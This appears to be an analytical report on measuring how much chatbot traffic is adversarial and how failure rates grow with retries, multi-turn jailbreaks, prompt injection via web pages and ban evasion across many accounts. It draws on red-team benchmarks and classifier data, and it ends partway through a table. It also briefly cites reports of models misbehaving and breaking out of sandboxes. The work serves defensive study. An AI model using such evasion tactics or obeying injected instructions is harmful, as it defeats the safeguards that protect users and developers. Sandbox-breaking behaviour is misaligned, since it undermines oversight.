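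Their new system works in two stages. The first is a detector that uses little compute and checks every exchange by monitoring the model's internal activity as it writes. If an exchange looks suspicious, a second classifier that uses more compute checks it, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse. The researchers tested the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, in a shadow deployment, meaning it processed live traffic but didn't act on it. The first stage sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

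Out of a million queries, the first stage would escalate about 55,000 and the full system would refuse about 500. Most of these escalations can be mistaken without much harm, since the user normally still gets an answer. The 5.5% escalation rate is a poor estimate of the share of attackers, since it is 110 times even the final flag rate. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also uses two stages, and that the first only checks whether the content is about biology, so its escalation rate would mostly measure interest in biology.

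The 500 refusals include both real attacks and false alarms. They could be 450 attempts to get help with a weapon and 50 questions from chemistry students, or 5 attempts and 495 questions, and the flag rate would be 0.05% either way. To correct the flag rate with the Rogan–Gladen formula, a developer would need to distinguish a false positive rate of 0.005% from one of 0.05%, which would take a test set of at least 100,000 queries known to be ordinary. Having experts read the 500 refused queries and count the real attempts would be much easier.

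The researchers treat the refusal rate mainly as a drawback. They list it with computing expense as something to minimize, and they describe their progress as a reduction in false positives. This framing makes sense only if real attempts to build weapons are a small part of the 0.05%.

The rate also depends on where the developer sets the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues tuned two earlier versions to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public log. On production traffic, however, one refused 0.073% of queries, nearly twice the other's 0.038%.

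0.05% is probably a fair upper limit for attempts to get help with these weapons. People hired to break the system made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability. Some attempts may have failed because the model refused on its own, so the test doesn't measure how many the classifiers would flag. The limit also applies only to a month in which the classifiers weren't blocking anyone. Once the classifiers start blocking requests, a user who rewords a refused question four times could add four more flags.

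### When Anthropic loosened its own classifiers

In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), Anthropic admitted to flagging too much. It had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would produce many false positives, because it thought misuse could be catastrophic and didn't want to delay the model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, such as interpreting lab results, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

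This is indirect evidence that few of the original fallbacks involved an attacker. Suppose there were 1,000 fallbacks before the update and 150 after. If the new classifier still caught every harmful request, at least 850 of the original fallbacks were false alarms. Anthropic claims only that the classifier generally still triggers on harmful content and on research that could be used for good or harm, so a few of the 850 may have been real attacks. But the remaining 150 also include requests from virologists and drug developers, which Fable 5 still passed to a weaker model, and some harmless requests that Anthropic blocks as a safety margin.

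Blocks fell again with Fable 5.2 in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If the total covered only these two categories, cybersecurity accounted for roughly three-quarters of the blocks under Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

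These percentages can't be combined into a current flag rate. Reducing June's 5% by 55% would give about 2%, but the June figure counted sessions with Fable 5, while the November comparison counted blocks with Fable 5.1, and Anthropic may have measured the 55% reduction from a different starting rate.

Anthropic's new classifier reduced biology fallbacks on Fable 5 by 85% in August. An outsider who used fallbacks to track attackers would have mistaken this for a drop in attempts to misuse the model for biology. To follow the adversarial share over time, a developer would have to run an unchanged classifier alongside each new one, or keep auditing random samples.

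### Misuse that the published rates leave out

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method from Anthropic's researchers that covers a wider range of misuse. Right after responding, Claude assesses the conversation for safety and records whether the user made a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should look at it, and whether Claude refused. The record of refusals is especially useful for estimating the adversarial share, because that share has to include failed attempts.

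On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures don't measure how much of the traffic is harmful. If 2,500 of a million conversations were harmful, the method would flag 1,950 of them along with nearly 10,000 ordinary ones, so only about 16% of its flags would be correct. Because the 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, using it to correct the flag rate would estimate the share of conversations that classifier would have flagged, rather than the share that are harmful.

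Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. Counts based on those methods must therefore have been too low for at least some kinds of misuse.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in the platforms where contractors chat with its models and give feedback. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges without the classifiers that guard against biological weapons. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the record of flags, so Anthropic would have to go back to the raw transcripts to find out how many exchanges would have been flagged. At the 0.05% rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured, there would have been about 66,500 flags, but the real number could have been very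 different because contractors aren't ordinary users.

Counts of banned accounts, such as the 832 that Guru and colleagues studied, are closer to a lower limit on the hostile share of accounts. But a total that covers every kind of ban would need correcting. Suppose a developer bans 100,000 of its 50 million accounts in six months, or 0.2%. If 10,000 of the bans were mistakes and 30,000 were for reasons such as payment fraud or a false age, 60,000 hostile accounts remain, or 0.12%. Their share of messages could be lower, since the developer may have closed many of them before they sent much.

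Developers also publish failure rates, which are easy to confuse with the adversarial share. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports misbehavior by the model, not by users, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. OpenAI's researchers likewise measured 63.4 harassment failures per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4. Adversarial users can't cause more failures than there are in total, so their share of responses, w, can be at most the overall failure rate, r, divided by the failure rate on their own requests, r_a. Without knowing r_a, we can infer almost nothing about w from r. If adversarial users got a harassing answer 10% of the time, they could account for at most 0.63% of GPT-5.4's responses, but if they succeeded only 1% of the time, the limit would be 6.3%.

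### Why an audited share is hard to find

None of these figures is an adversarial share measured by auditing both flagged and unflagged traffic. Anthropic may have some of the data needed to calculate one. The company states on an older page, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, that it tracks metrics on users who break its rules and that its staff regularly audit its classifiers.

Anthropic said it redacted its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) to remove proprietary information, details that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses that it was still refining. The risk of helping attackers is a strong reason to withhold a list of the attacks that classifiers miss, but a much weaker reason to withhold a single overall percentage, from which an attacker would learn almost nothing about how to get through. Meta and YouTube publish the prevalence of rule-breaking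 content even though they also have users who try to evade detection.

Commercial worries may matter more, because a company that looked harder for hostile users would find more of them and might then appear to have a worse problem than a competitor that hadn't looked. Companies would also have to agree on a definition of a hostile user and a unit of counting before anyone could compare their numbers.

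Privacy is another obstacle. For Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, Anthropic now keeps all traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from other companies' platforms. It promises to use this data only for safety and to log every time staff look at it. The policy should make it easier to audit traffic that Anthropic previously didn't keep, at least for these models, and Anthropic says one of its purposes is to reduce false positives.

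### The figures side by side

In the last column, "above" means the true share is probably no higher than the figure, and "below" means it is probably no lower.

| Figure | What it counts | Traffic | Limit on the adversarial share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 5% | Sessions that trigger a safeguard | Fable 5, early data, June 2026 | Above, for the covered fields only |
| About 0.03% | Traffic affected by limits on building frontier models | Fable 5, forecast before launch | None |
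| Under 0.1% | Organisations affected by the same limits | Fable 5, forecast before launch | None |
| About 8% | Benchmark tasks with a fallback | Fable 5, tests with no attackers | None |
| 0.38% | Added refusals by the early Constitutional Classifiers | Production traffic, reported in 2025 | Above, roughly, for weapons only |
| 5.5% | Traffic escalated by the first stage | Sonnet 4.5, December 2025 | Above, for weapons only, but far too high to be useful |
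| 0.05% | Queries flagged for refusal by both stages together | Sonnet 4.5, December 2025 | Above, for weapons only, if the system misses few attempts |
| About 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks after an update | Fable 5, August 2026 | None |
| About 55% fewer | Blocks compared with Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2, November 2026 | None |
| 832 | Accounts banned for malicious cyber activity | Claude, March 2025 to March 2026 | Below, for accounts only |
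| Under 0.01% | Completions in which the model misbehaved | Monitored traffic, Fable 5.1 system card | None |

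## What happens to a failure rate when users can try again?

A developer can use the failure rate per message to estimate how many bad answers a model will give, but not how many users will get one, because that depends on how often people try again. Someone who wants a forbidden answer needs the model to fail only once, and after a refusal they lose little more than the time it takes to reword the request.

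Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, so it fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The repeated-attempt success rate, which is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 2% chance of producing an unsafe answer, a user who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 64% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.98^50). If fifty people send one message each, each person has only a 2% chance, although the average number of unsafe answers is one in both cases.

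Lowering p delays a persistent user without stopping them. A user needs 35 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once when p is 2%, and about 6,900 when p is 0.01%. Few people would type that many messages, but a program could send them.

### Requests that never succeed

The formula assumes that every request is equally likely to succeed. Suppose instead that half of all requests never succeed and the other half succeed on 4% of tries. The average per-attempt rate is still 2%. Within 50 tries, 87% of the second half succeed, which is about 44% of all requests. The table also includes a more extreme case, in which the model always grants 2% of requests and never grants the others.

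| Attempts | Every request at 2% | Half at 0%, half at 4% | 2% always succeed, the rest never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 44% | 2% |
| 200 | 98% | 50% | 2% |

A developer who tests each request once can't tell whether all requests are equally likely to succeed or some are more likely than others. For a given average success rate per attempt, the chance of succeeding at least once over repeated attempts is highest when requests are equally likely to succeed, provided users don't get better with practice. When requests differ, users waste many attempts on ones that can't succeed.

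### Users who learn

Adaptive users get better with practice, because a refusal often shows which part of the request triggered it. Suppose a user's first attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the chance rises by half a percentage point with each later attempt. The user then has a 28% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, compared with 10% for someone whose chance stays at 1%.

Users also learn from each other. Once somebody posts a jailbreak that works, another person's first attempt may be as likely to work as the hundredth attempt of the person who found it. Earlier attempts in a conversation affect later ones even if the user learns nothing, because the model's input includes its earlier refusals.

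When users learn from earlier attempts, their success rate over repeated attempts rises above what the formula predicts, but differences between requests lower it. The only way to find out which effect is larger for a particular model is to measure them.

### What persistence and stopping do to a log

Persistent users also account for a larger share of messages than of users. Imagine 1,000 users who each want something the model should refuse. Of these, 900 try once and 100 try 20 times, regardless of the result. The 100 persistent users send 2,000 of the 2,900 messages, or 69%. If each attempt has a 2% chance of getting an unsafe answer, the failure rate per message is 2%, but about 5% of users get at least one unsafe answer. If the persistent users tried 40 times each, the number of adversarial messages would rise to 4,900, even though the number of adversarial users stayed the same.

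Most people stop once they have what they want. If all requests were equally difficult, this wouldn't change the success rate in the log, because every attempt would still have the same chance of succeeding. But when some requests are harder than others, the easy ones soon succeed and stop adding attempts to the log, while the hard ones keep adding failures.

Suppose users make 1,000 different requests. Half of the requests can't succeed, and the other half have a 4% chance on each attempt. Users try each request up to 50 times and stop if it succeeds. The success rate on first attempts is 2%. Across all attempts it is 1.2%, or about 435 successes in 35,900 attempts, because the impossible requests account for 70% of the attempts. On 50th attempts it is about 0.5%. A developer who saw this decline might conclude that users run out of ideas, even though each request's chance of success stayed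 the same.

A developer can avoid the mistake by grouping messages that pursue the same request, then reporting the success rate on first attempts separately from the share of requests that eventually succeed. Retries from a new conversation or a second account will still be hard to link.

Because users stop once they get an answer, an old log is also a poor guide to how a stricter model will perform. Suppose the old model granted a harmful request every time, so 1,000 users each sent it once. A new model grants it 10% of the time. A developer who replays the 1,000 messages will forecast 100 unsafe answers. But if users keep trying until they succeed, up to five times each, they will send about 4,100 messages and get about 410 unsafe answers. The old log contains none of those retries because the old model never refused the request.

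Competition rules can have a similar effect. Anthropic's reporting on Claude Sonnet 5 includes a contest in which expert red-teamers competed for prizes. Between 0.19% and 14.29% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Each red-teamer could submit at most one successful attack per scenario against each model, but the rules as described set no such limit on failures. Someone who found an attack that worked every time could therefore count it only once for that scenario and model.

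### Asking the same thing 100 times

The simplest way to measure the effect of retries is to send the same request repeatedly. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, did this with 50 harmful requests and Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small open model from 2023. They used no jailbreak and kept the software's default randomness setting. In their main comparison, none of the 50 unmodified requests succeeded. When they sent each one 100 times, half succeeded at least once.

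If all requests were equally difficult, a success rate of 50% within 100 attempts would correspond to about 0.7% per attempt. At that rate, a test that tried each of the 50 requests once would find no failures about 70% of the time. A perfect score on a small single-attempt test is therefore weak evidence that a persistent user will not succeed.

The 50% comes from a language model that graded how specific and convincing each answer was. A cruder grader, which only checked for common refusal phrases, gave a figure of 100%, although some answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request. Repeated attempts magnify such grading errors. A grader that wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successes will record at least one false success for 63% of requests when each is tried 100 times.

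### Success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts

Figures for newer models mostly concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The attacker is a third party, and the user is the victim. Gray Swan, a security firm, built several of the tests that Anthropic uses. One uses attacks that thousands of red-teamers refined in a public contest, limited to those that worked on several models.

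The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 in this benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. With p = 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is close to the measured rate, but 99% for a hundred. The measured rate also depends on which attacks the benchmark includes and how it grades them. After Gray Swan corrected some grading errors, Anthropic reported a rate of 16.5% within a hundred attempts for Opus 4.5, counting hidden instructions alone. The rate for Opus 4.6 was 14.8%, or 21.7% with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers.

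The next table compares other results from Anthropic's system cards with the formula. All the models used extended thinking. None had additional safeguards, except possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran as it does in OpenAI's public service.

| Model and test | Per-attempt rate | Attempts | Measured success | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 10.0% | 45% |
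| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | about 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed tasks | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Opus 5, mixed tasks | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 32.5% | 67% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 7.1% | 66% |
| Opus 5, browsing | 3.70% | 10 | 8.5% | 31% |

The formula's prediction is too high in every row. In the coding and computer-use tests, Gray Swan's automated attacker was built to improve with experience. That should have pushed the results above the prediction, so the differences between scenarios must have had a larger effect in the opposite direction. The clearest case is the computer-use test of Opus 5, where Anthropic ran 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios and all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario.

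This concentration means that the size of the gap between two models can depend on the measure. In the browsing test, attackers succeeded in 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5, about four times the rate. But they succeeded at least once in 11 of the 129 scenarios with Opus 5 and in 9 with Sonnet 5.

A safeguard can also lower the share of attacks that succeed without lowering the number of scenarios in which at least one succeeds. When Anthropic added detectors for hidden instructions to Mythos 5 in the coding test, the per-attempt rate fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. The increase may well be chance. With Opus 5, the same kind of detector cut both measures by about two-thirds, from 0.56% to 0.18% of attempts and from 13 scenarios to 4. In the browsing test, a stronger set of safeguards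 stopped every attack on Opus 5.

### Single messages and whole conversations

Other tests let an attacker continue a conversation after a refusal. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared such attacks with single-message ones on 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also ran 1,456 conversations across the 15 models combined. These conversations included 6,986 attacks in total, and the attacker could adapt to the replies. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against seven of the models.

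| Model | Single message | Several turns | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | +55.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% | +54.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% | +19.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | +21.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | +9.0 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | −26.2 |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | −34.7 |

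For eight of the 15 models, the two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. Conley and Chang conclude that a low single-message rate doesn't reliably predict how well a model will resist attacks in a longer exchange. They work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so benefits when customers take these attacks seriously.

Extra turns alone can't make an attacker less successful, because an attacker who is allowed several messages can always send the best single prompt and stop. The drops for Amazon's Nova models must therefore come from other differences between the tests, such as the choice of prompts or a gentler opening message. Those differences could also explain part of the increases, including the 55-point rise for Gemini 3 Pro.

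The rates are shares of attacks rather than conversations, and each conversation contained about 4.8 attacks on average. If that average held for Claude Opus 4.5, its 11.2% rate could mean that attackers succeeded at least once in anywhere from 11% of conversations, if the successes were bunched together, to 54%, if no conversation had more than one.

Anthropic found a similar contrast in its tests of Opus 5. On child safety, the model without a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) answered 100% of single harmful requests safely, but behaved appropriately throughout only 86% of longer conversations. With the Claude.ai system prompt, the figure for conversations was 99%. On suicide and self-harm, the model without a system prompt scored 99.3% on single messages and 69% on conversations. With the Claude.ai prompt, it scored 100% and 90%.

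A conversation fails this test if any part of it goes wrong, so part of the gap comes from having more chances to fail. If failures were independent, a 1.5% failure rate per reply would reduce the pass rate to 86% in a conversation with ten replies. The standards also differ, because a harmless answer can still fall short of what Anthropic's experts consider appropriate in a conversation about suicide.

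Progress on tests of single requests doesn't guarantee progress on tests of longer conversations, or the reverse. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did slightly worse than Opus 5 on single harmful requests. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations.

### Attackers who aren't a sample of users

A developer can't multiply any of these rates by a share of users, because no test drew its attackers from the people who use the product. Some attackers were experts competing for money, and others were programs trained on the same scenarios that Anthropic later used to score the models. For the contest benchmarks, Gray Swan selected attacks that had already worked elsewhere. Conley and Chang warn that their results reflect the deliberately difficult prompts they chose and don't estimate how often such failures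 happen in real use. They also tested the models without the filters that a finished product might have.

The tests may overstate or understate how often real attackers succeed. Anthropic expected real attackers to succeed less often than its computer-use test of Opus 4.6 suggests, because real situations are more complicated and give attackers fewer advantages. But for Opus 4.5, Anthropic cautioned that determined attackers with enough time to work on specific weaknesses would probably do better than the contest attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark.

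A forecast needs both an accurate curve of success against attempts and data on how many attempts real users make. That data has to come from studies of what users do after a refusal. Suppose a group of hostile users succeeded at the rates The Decoder reports for Opus 4.5. If 90% of them tried once, 9% tried ten times and 1% tried a hundred times, about 8% would succeed at least once. With the same model and the same number of hostile users, about 34% would succeed at least once if half tried once and half tried a hundred times.

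Results for prompt injection are especially hard to apply to users who write to the model directly. These users see every reply and can adjust to it, while someone who hides instructions in a web page may never see how the model reacted.

### Limits on the number of attempts

The best objection to the formula is that nobody gets unlimited attempts. Developers monitor traffic and ban accounts, and someone who fails 50 times in a row leaves them 50 failed attempts as evidence. Anthropic calls the conditions of its Opus 5 tests deliberately permissive and notes that in practice repeated attempts increase the chance of detection.

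Bans can make a large difference. Suppose that after each failed attempt there is a probability d that the developer bans the account before the next one. The user succeeds on the first attempt with probability p, and fails but survives to try again with probability (1 − p)(1 − d). Adding up the chances over all possible attempts gives a total probability of success of

p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

If each attempt has a chance p = 2% of succeeding and there are no bans, a user who never gives up will eventually succeed. If each failed attempt also carries a chance d = 5% of a ban, the user's chance of ever succeeding falls to 29%, and if d is 20%, it falls to 9%. Bans also make improvements to the model have a larger effect on whether the user succeeds. When d is 20%, halving p to 1% cuts the user's chance roughly in half, to 5%, whereas a user with unlimited attempts would still succeed after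 about twice as many attempts on average.

But a ban limits attempts per account, not per person. With d at 20%, a user who can open five accounts in turn has a 38% chance of success, compared with 9% for a user with one account. The three companies that Anthropic accused in February 2026 of copying Claude had about 24,000 accounts between them. A group of people who share what they learn can also spread their attempts across accounts, so that no single account fails often enough to stand out.

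A developer could estimate d by counting how many attempts adversarial accounts made before it banned them. This would leave out accounts the developer never caught, so the estimate would probably be too high. Raising d also hurts well-meaning adaptive users, because a novelist who rewords a refused murder scene ten times can look much like an attacker.

Account bans do little against prompt injection, since the attacker doesn't need an account. As Anthropic points out, one set of instructions on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it, so each visit gives the attacker another attempt. In the mixed-task test, Opus 5 had a 0.2% chance of obeying injected instructions on a single attempt. At that rate, if 10,000 agents read the page, about 20 would obey.

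## Does the adversarial share stay the same after a release?

A release can change who uses a model and what kinds of messages they send, but a developer who forecasts the new model's failures from old traffic assumes that both stay the same. Curious testers come to see what the new model refuses, and news of a failure brings people who want to reproduce it. When the developer fixes the failure, some of these people give up, some look for another method, and some take their requests to a different product.

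These reactions can change the adversarial share (w), the failure rate on adversarial traffic (r_a), or both. If hostile users arrive or leave, w changes. If they stay but switch to a method that works better, w stays the same and r_a rises.

### When half the attackers switch methods

Suppose again that 0.5% of messages are adversarial, and that the model fails on 20% of those and on 0.01% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is about 0.11%. The developer then trains a new version to resist the jailbreak that most attackers use. When the developer replays the old traffic, the new version fails on only 5% of adversarial messages, so the developer forecasts an overall failure rate of about 0.035%.

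That forecast is right only if attackers keep using the jailbreak that no longer works. For example, if half of the adversarial traffic moves to a method that still succeeds 20% of the time, r_a becomes 12.5% and the overall rate is about 0.072%, twice the forecast.

| Reaction to the fix | w | r_a | Overall failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers carry on as before | 0.5% | 5% | 0.035% |
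| Half of the adversarial traffic disappears | 0.25% | 5% | 0.022% |
| Half of it moves to a method that still works | 0.5% | 12.5% | 0.072% |
| All of it moves | 0.5% | 20% | 0.110% |
| Half of it moves, and publicity doubles the total | 1% | 12.5% | 0.135% |

In the third row, the fix cuts failures by about a third instead of two-thirds. If half the traffic moves and w also rises to 0.8%, the new version will fail as often as the old one did. Replaying the old messages can't show which row to expect, because attackers wrote them for the old model.

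### Forecasts that change the outcome

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. One of their examples is a bank that expects a customer to default on a loan and so charges a high interest rate, which makes a default more likely. A traffic forecast is also performative when drivers read it and choose another road.

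In Perdomo and colleagues' theory, each model brings about its own distribution of data. A model's *performative risk* is its average error on that data, and its *decoupled risk* is its average error on data that a different model brought about. A developer who replays old conversations with a new model measures the decoupled risk. In the example above, the decoupled risk is 0.035%, while the performative risk is 0.072% if half the adversarial traffic moves.

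One response is to keep updating the forecast as new data comes in. Perdomo and colleagues analyse this with a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. As an invented example, suppose the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 70% raises the chance to 74%. Updating the forecast to 74% raises the chance to 74.8%, and further updates converge on 75%, where the forecast equals the chance. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point *performatively stable*.

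Repeated updating provably reaches a stable point if the measure of error is mathematically well behaved, roughly like a smooth bowl with a single lowest point, and if a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. If any of these conditions fails, the updates may never settle. Even if they settle, the developer may have only an accurate forecast of a high failure rate.

Jailbreaks may well violate the condition about small changes. A minor patch that blocks one popular prompt could move everyone who used that prompt to another within a day. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that releasing the same model at two different times would produce the same data. This is unlikely for a chatbot, because people publish new jailbreaks and rival products appear in the meantime.

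*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from people's motives, whereas Perdomo and colleagues don't need to know why people react. It describes a game between a Jury, which designs a rule for classifying people, and a Contestant, who knows the rule and can alter the information that the Jury sees. The Contestant alters it only when the better result is worth the trouble. A user who rewords a forbidden request is in the Contestant's position, because the user changes the wording but still wants the same thing.

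On this view, the number of attackers who switch after a fix depends on how much effort switching takes. Suppose that half of them could find another method in ten minutes, the other half would need a week, and none would spend more than an hour to get the answer. The first half will switch. If one of them then posts the method online, the other half can copy it in a few seconds, and they will switch too.

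Hardt and colleagues assume that people know the rule exactly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) drops this assumption and has the Contestant estimate the rule from examples of its decisions. This is closer to the position of chatbot users, who can't inspect a safeguard but can see which requests it refuses. Some will guess wrong and waste effort on methods that fail.

The two theories need different information. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), performative prediction assumes that the data responds smoothly to the model, while the survey's other approaches model people's goals. A developer with logs from before and after several earlier releases could estimate the typical response directly. A developer with data from only one release would have to reason about what attackers want and how much effort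 they will spend.

### How jailbreaks changed during 2023

Piet, Huang and colleagues built the JailbreaksOverTime dataset to test how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. They trained a detector on the first month of data and ran it, unchanged, on the next nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

The detector's sensitivity fell from 99.8% to 94.5%. This has little effect on measurements of the adversarial share, since a developer who kept using the old figure would report a true share of 0.25% as about 0.24%. The drop matters much more if the developer also uses the detector to block jailbreaks, because 55 in every thousand would get past it instead of 2.

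Regular retraining prevented most of this. Each week, Piet and colleagues had the detector label the new messages, then retrained it on those labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while a detector that was never retrained missed about 4%. Retraining on human labels did no better. A detector can learn from its own labels only if most new jailbreaks resemble ones it already recognises, so this result is also evidence that the jailbreaks changed gradually.

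The method worked less well when Piet and colleagues began with one week of labelled data instead of a month. When they tested two types of automated attack that were absent from the dataset, the regularly retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the successful ones. A second method, which checks whether a suspicious prompt also unlocks other harmful requests, caught 51% and 79%.

The dataset can't show whether the adversarial *share* changed, because Piet and colleagues set the number of jailbreaks themselves, drawing ten for each day from a pool of 76. Most of the jailbreaks came from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people voted for the jailbreaks that worked. Piet and colleagues assumed that novices pick prompts with many votes and that experienced users pick prompts that are gaining votes quickly. The changing mix of jailbreaks therefore depends on this assumption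 and on one website's votes.

Piet and colleagues say the change happens because developers train their models against known jailbreaks and users then move on to others. This is plausible, but they did not compare the timing of new jailbreaks with that of fixes. They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector, and attackers who did might have learned to evade it much faster.

### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

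The users of Claude Fable 5 and their conditions of use changed several times in its first month. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, someone soon claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon separately reported a way around its safeguards. After learning of that report, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12.

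The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

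A developer in this position would have had to estimate a weight for July from only three or four days of traffic. People who want to test a new model's limits are probably over-represented in its first days. Conditions had also changed by July. Anthropic opened a program on HackerOne, a website where security researchers report flaws, and invited people to submit jailbreaks for Fable 5. Everyone who accepted would add adversarial traffic. But after July 7 most subscribers had to buy credits to use the model, which may have put off people who were only curious.

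The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging, so Fable 5's flag rate could have risen in July even if nobody's behavior had changed. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, so stricter screening of Fable 5 also changes Opus 4.8's traffic. Suppose Opus 4.8 receives a million requests a day, 5,000 of them adversarial, and another 20,000 arrive from Fable 5, 2,000 of them adversarial. The adversarial share of Opus 4.8's traffic then rises from 0.5% to about 0.69%.

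The figure of over 99% covers only the technique in Amazon's report. Like the 5% failure rate in the invented example, it applies only if attackers keep doing what they did before. Anthropic expects people to find other jailbreaks and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant. Its account of these weeks includes no adversarial share for June or July, so the episode shows several ways a share can change but not how much this one did.

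Campaigns to copy a model provide firmer evidence that a release can redirect traffic. MiniMax, which ran one of these campaigns, moved nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within a day of its release. According to Anthropic, bans had a less lasting effect because the resellers these campaigns used replaced each banned account with a new one.

### Scoring how dangerous a jailbreak is

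Anthropic found in tests that weaker models, including some of its own, could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. The company therefore considered the jailbreak minor and argued that the industry needed an agreed way to judge severity. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from CJS-0 for findings that give an attacker nothing new to CJS-4 for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

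The level is the sum of four scores. They measure how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. Reviewers can raise the level if they think it is too low, but they can't lower it.

Two of the scores are relevant to the weights in a forecast, because a jailbreak that is hard to find and takes skill to use will probably stay with a few people, while one that is public and works on the first try could soon account for much of the adversarial traffic. The score for how easily attackers can find a jailbreak is zero if a trusted researcher keeps it secret and rises to the maximum once it is public. A developer could treat publication as a signal to revise the weight it assumed for that jailbreak.

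Scores can also fall without any change to the model. Anthropic's example is a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Before anyone knew of the flaw, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0. A forecast that only counts successful jailbreaks would count both cases the same.

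### The surge of image requests to Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where anyone can see the images it makes for people. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest surged on December 31, when Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many.

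On January 8 or 9, X limited image generation on Grok's account to paying users. About a week later, it announced that the account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. Several groups measured the share of sexualised images at different stages.

| Period | Source | What counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dec 25 to Jan 1 | AI Forensics | A person in minimal attire | 53% of images |
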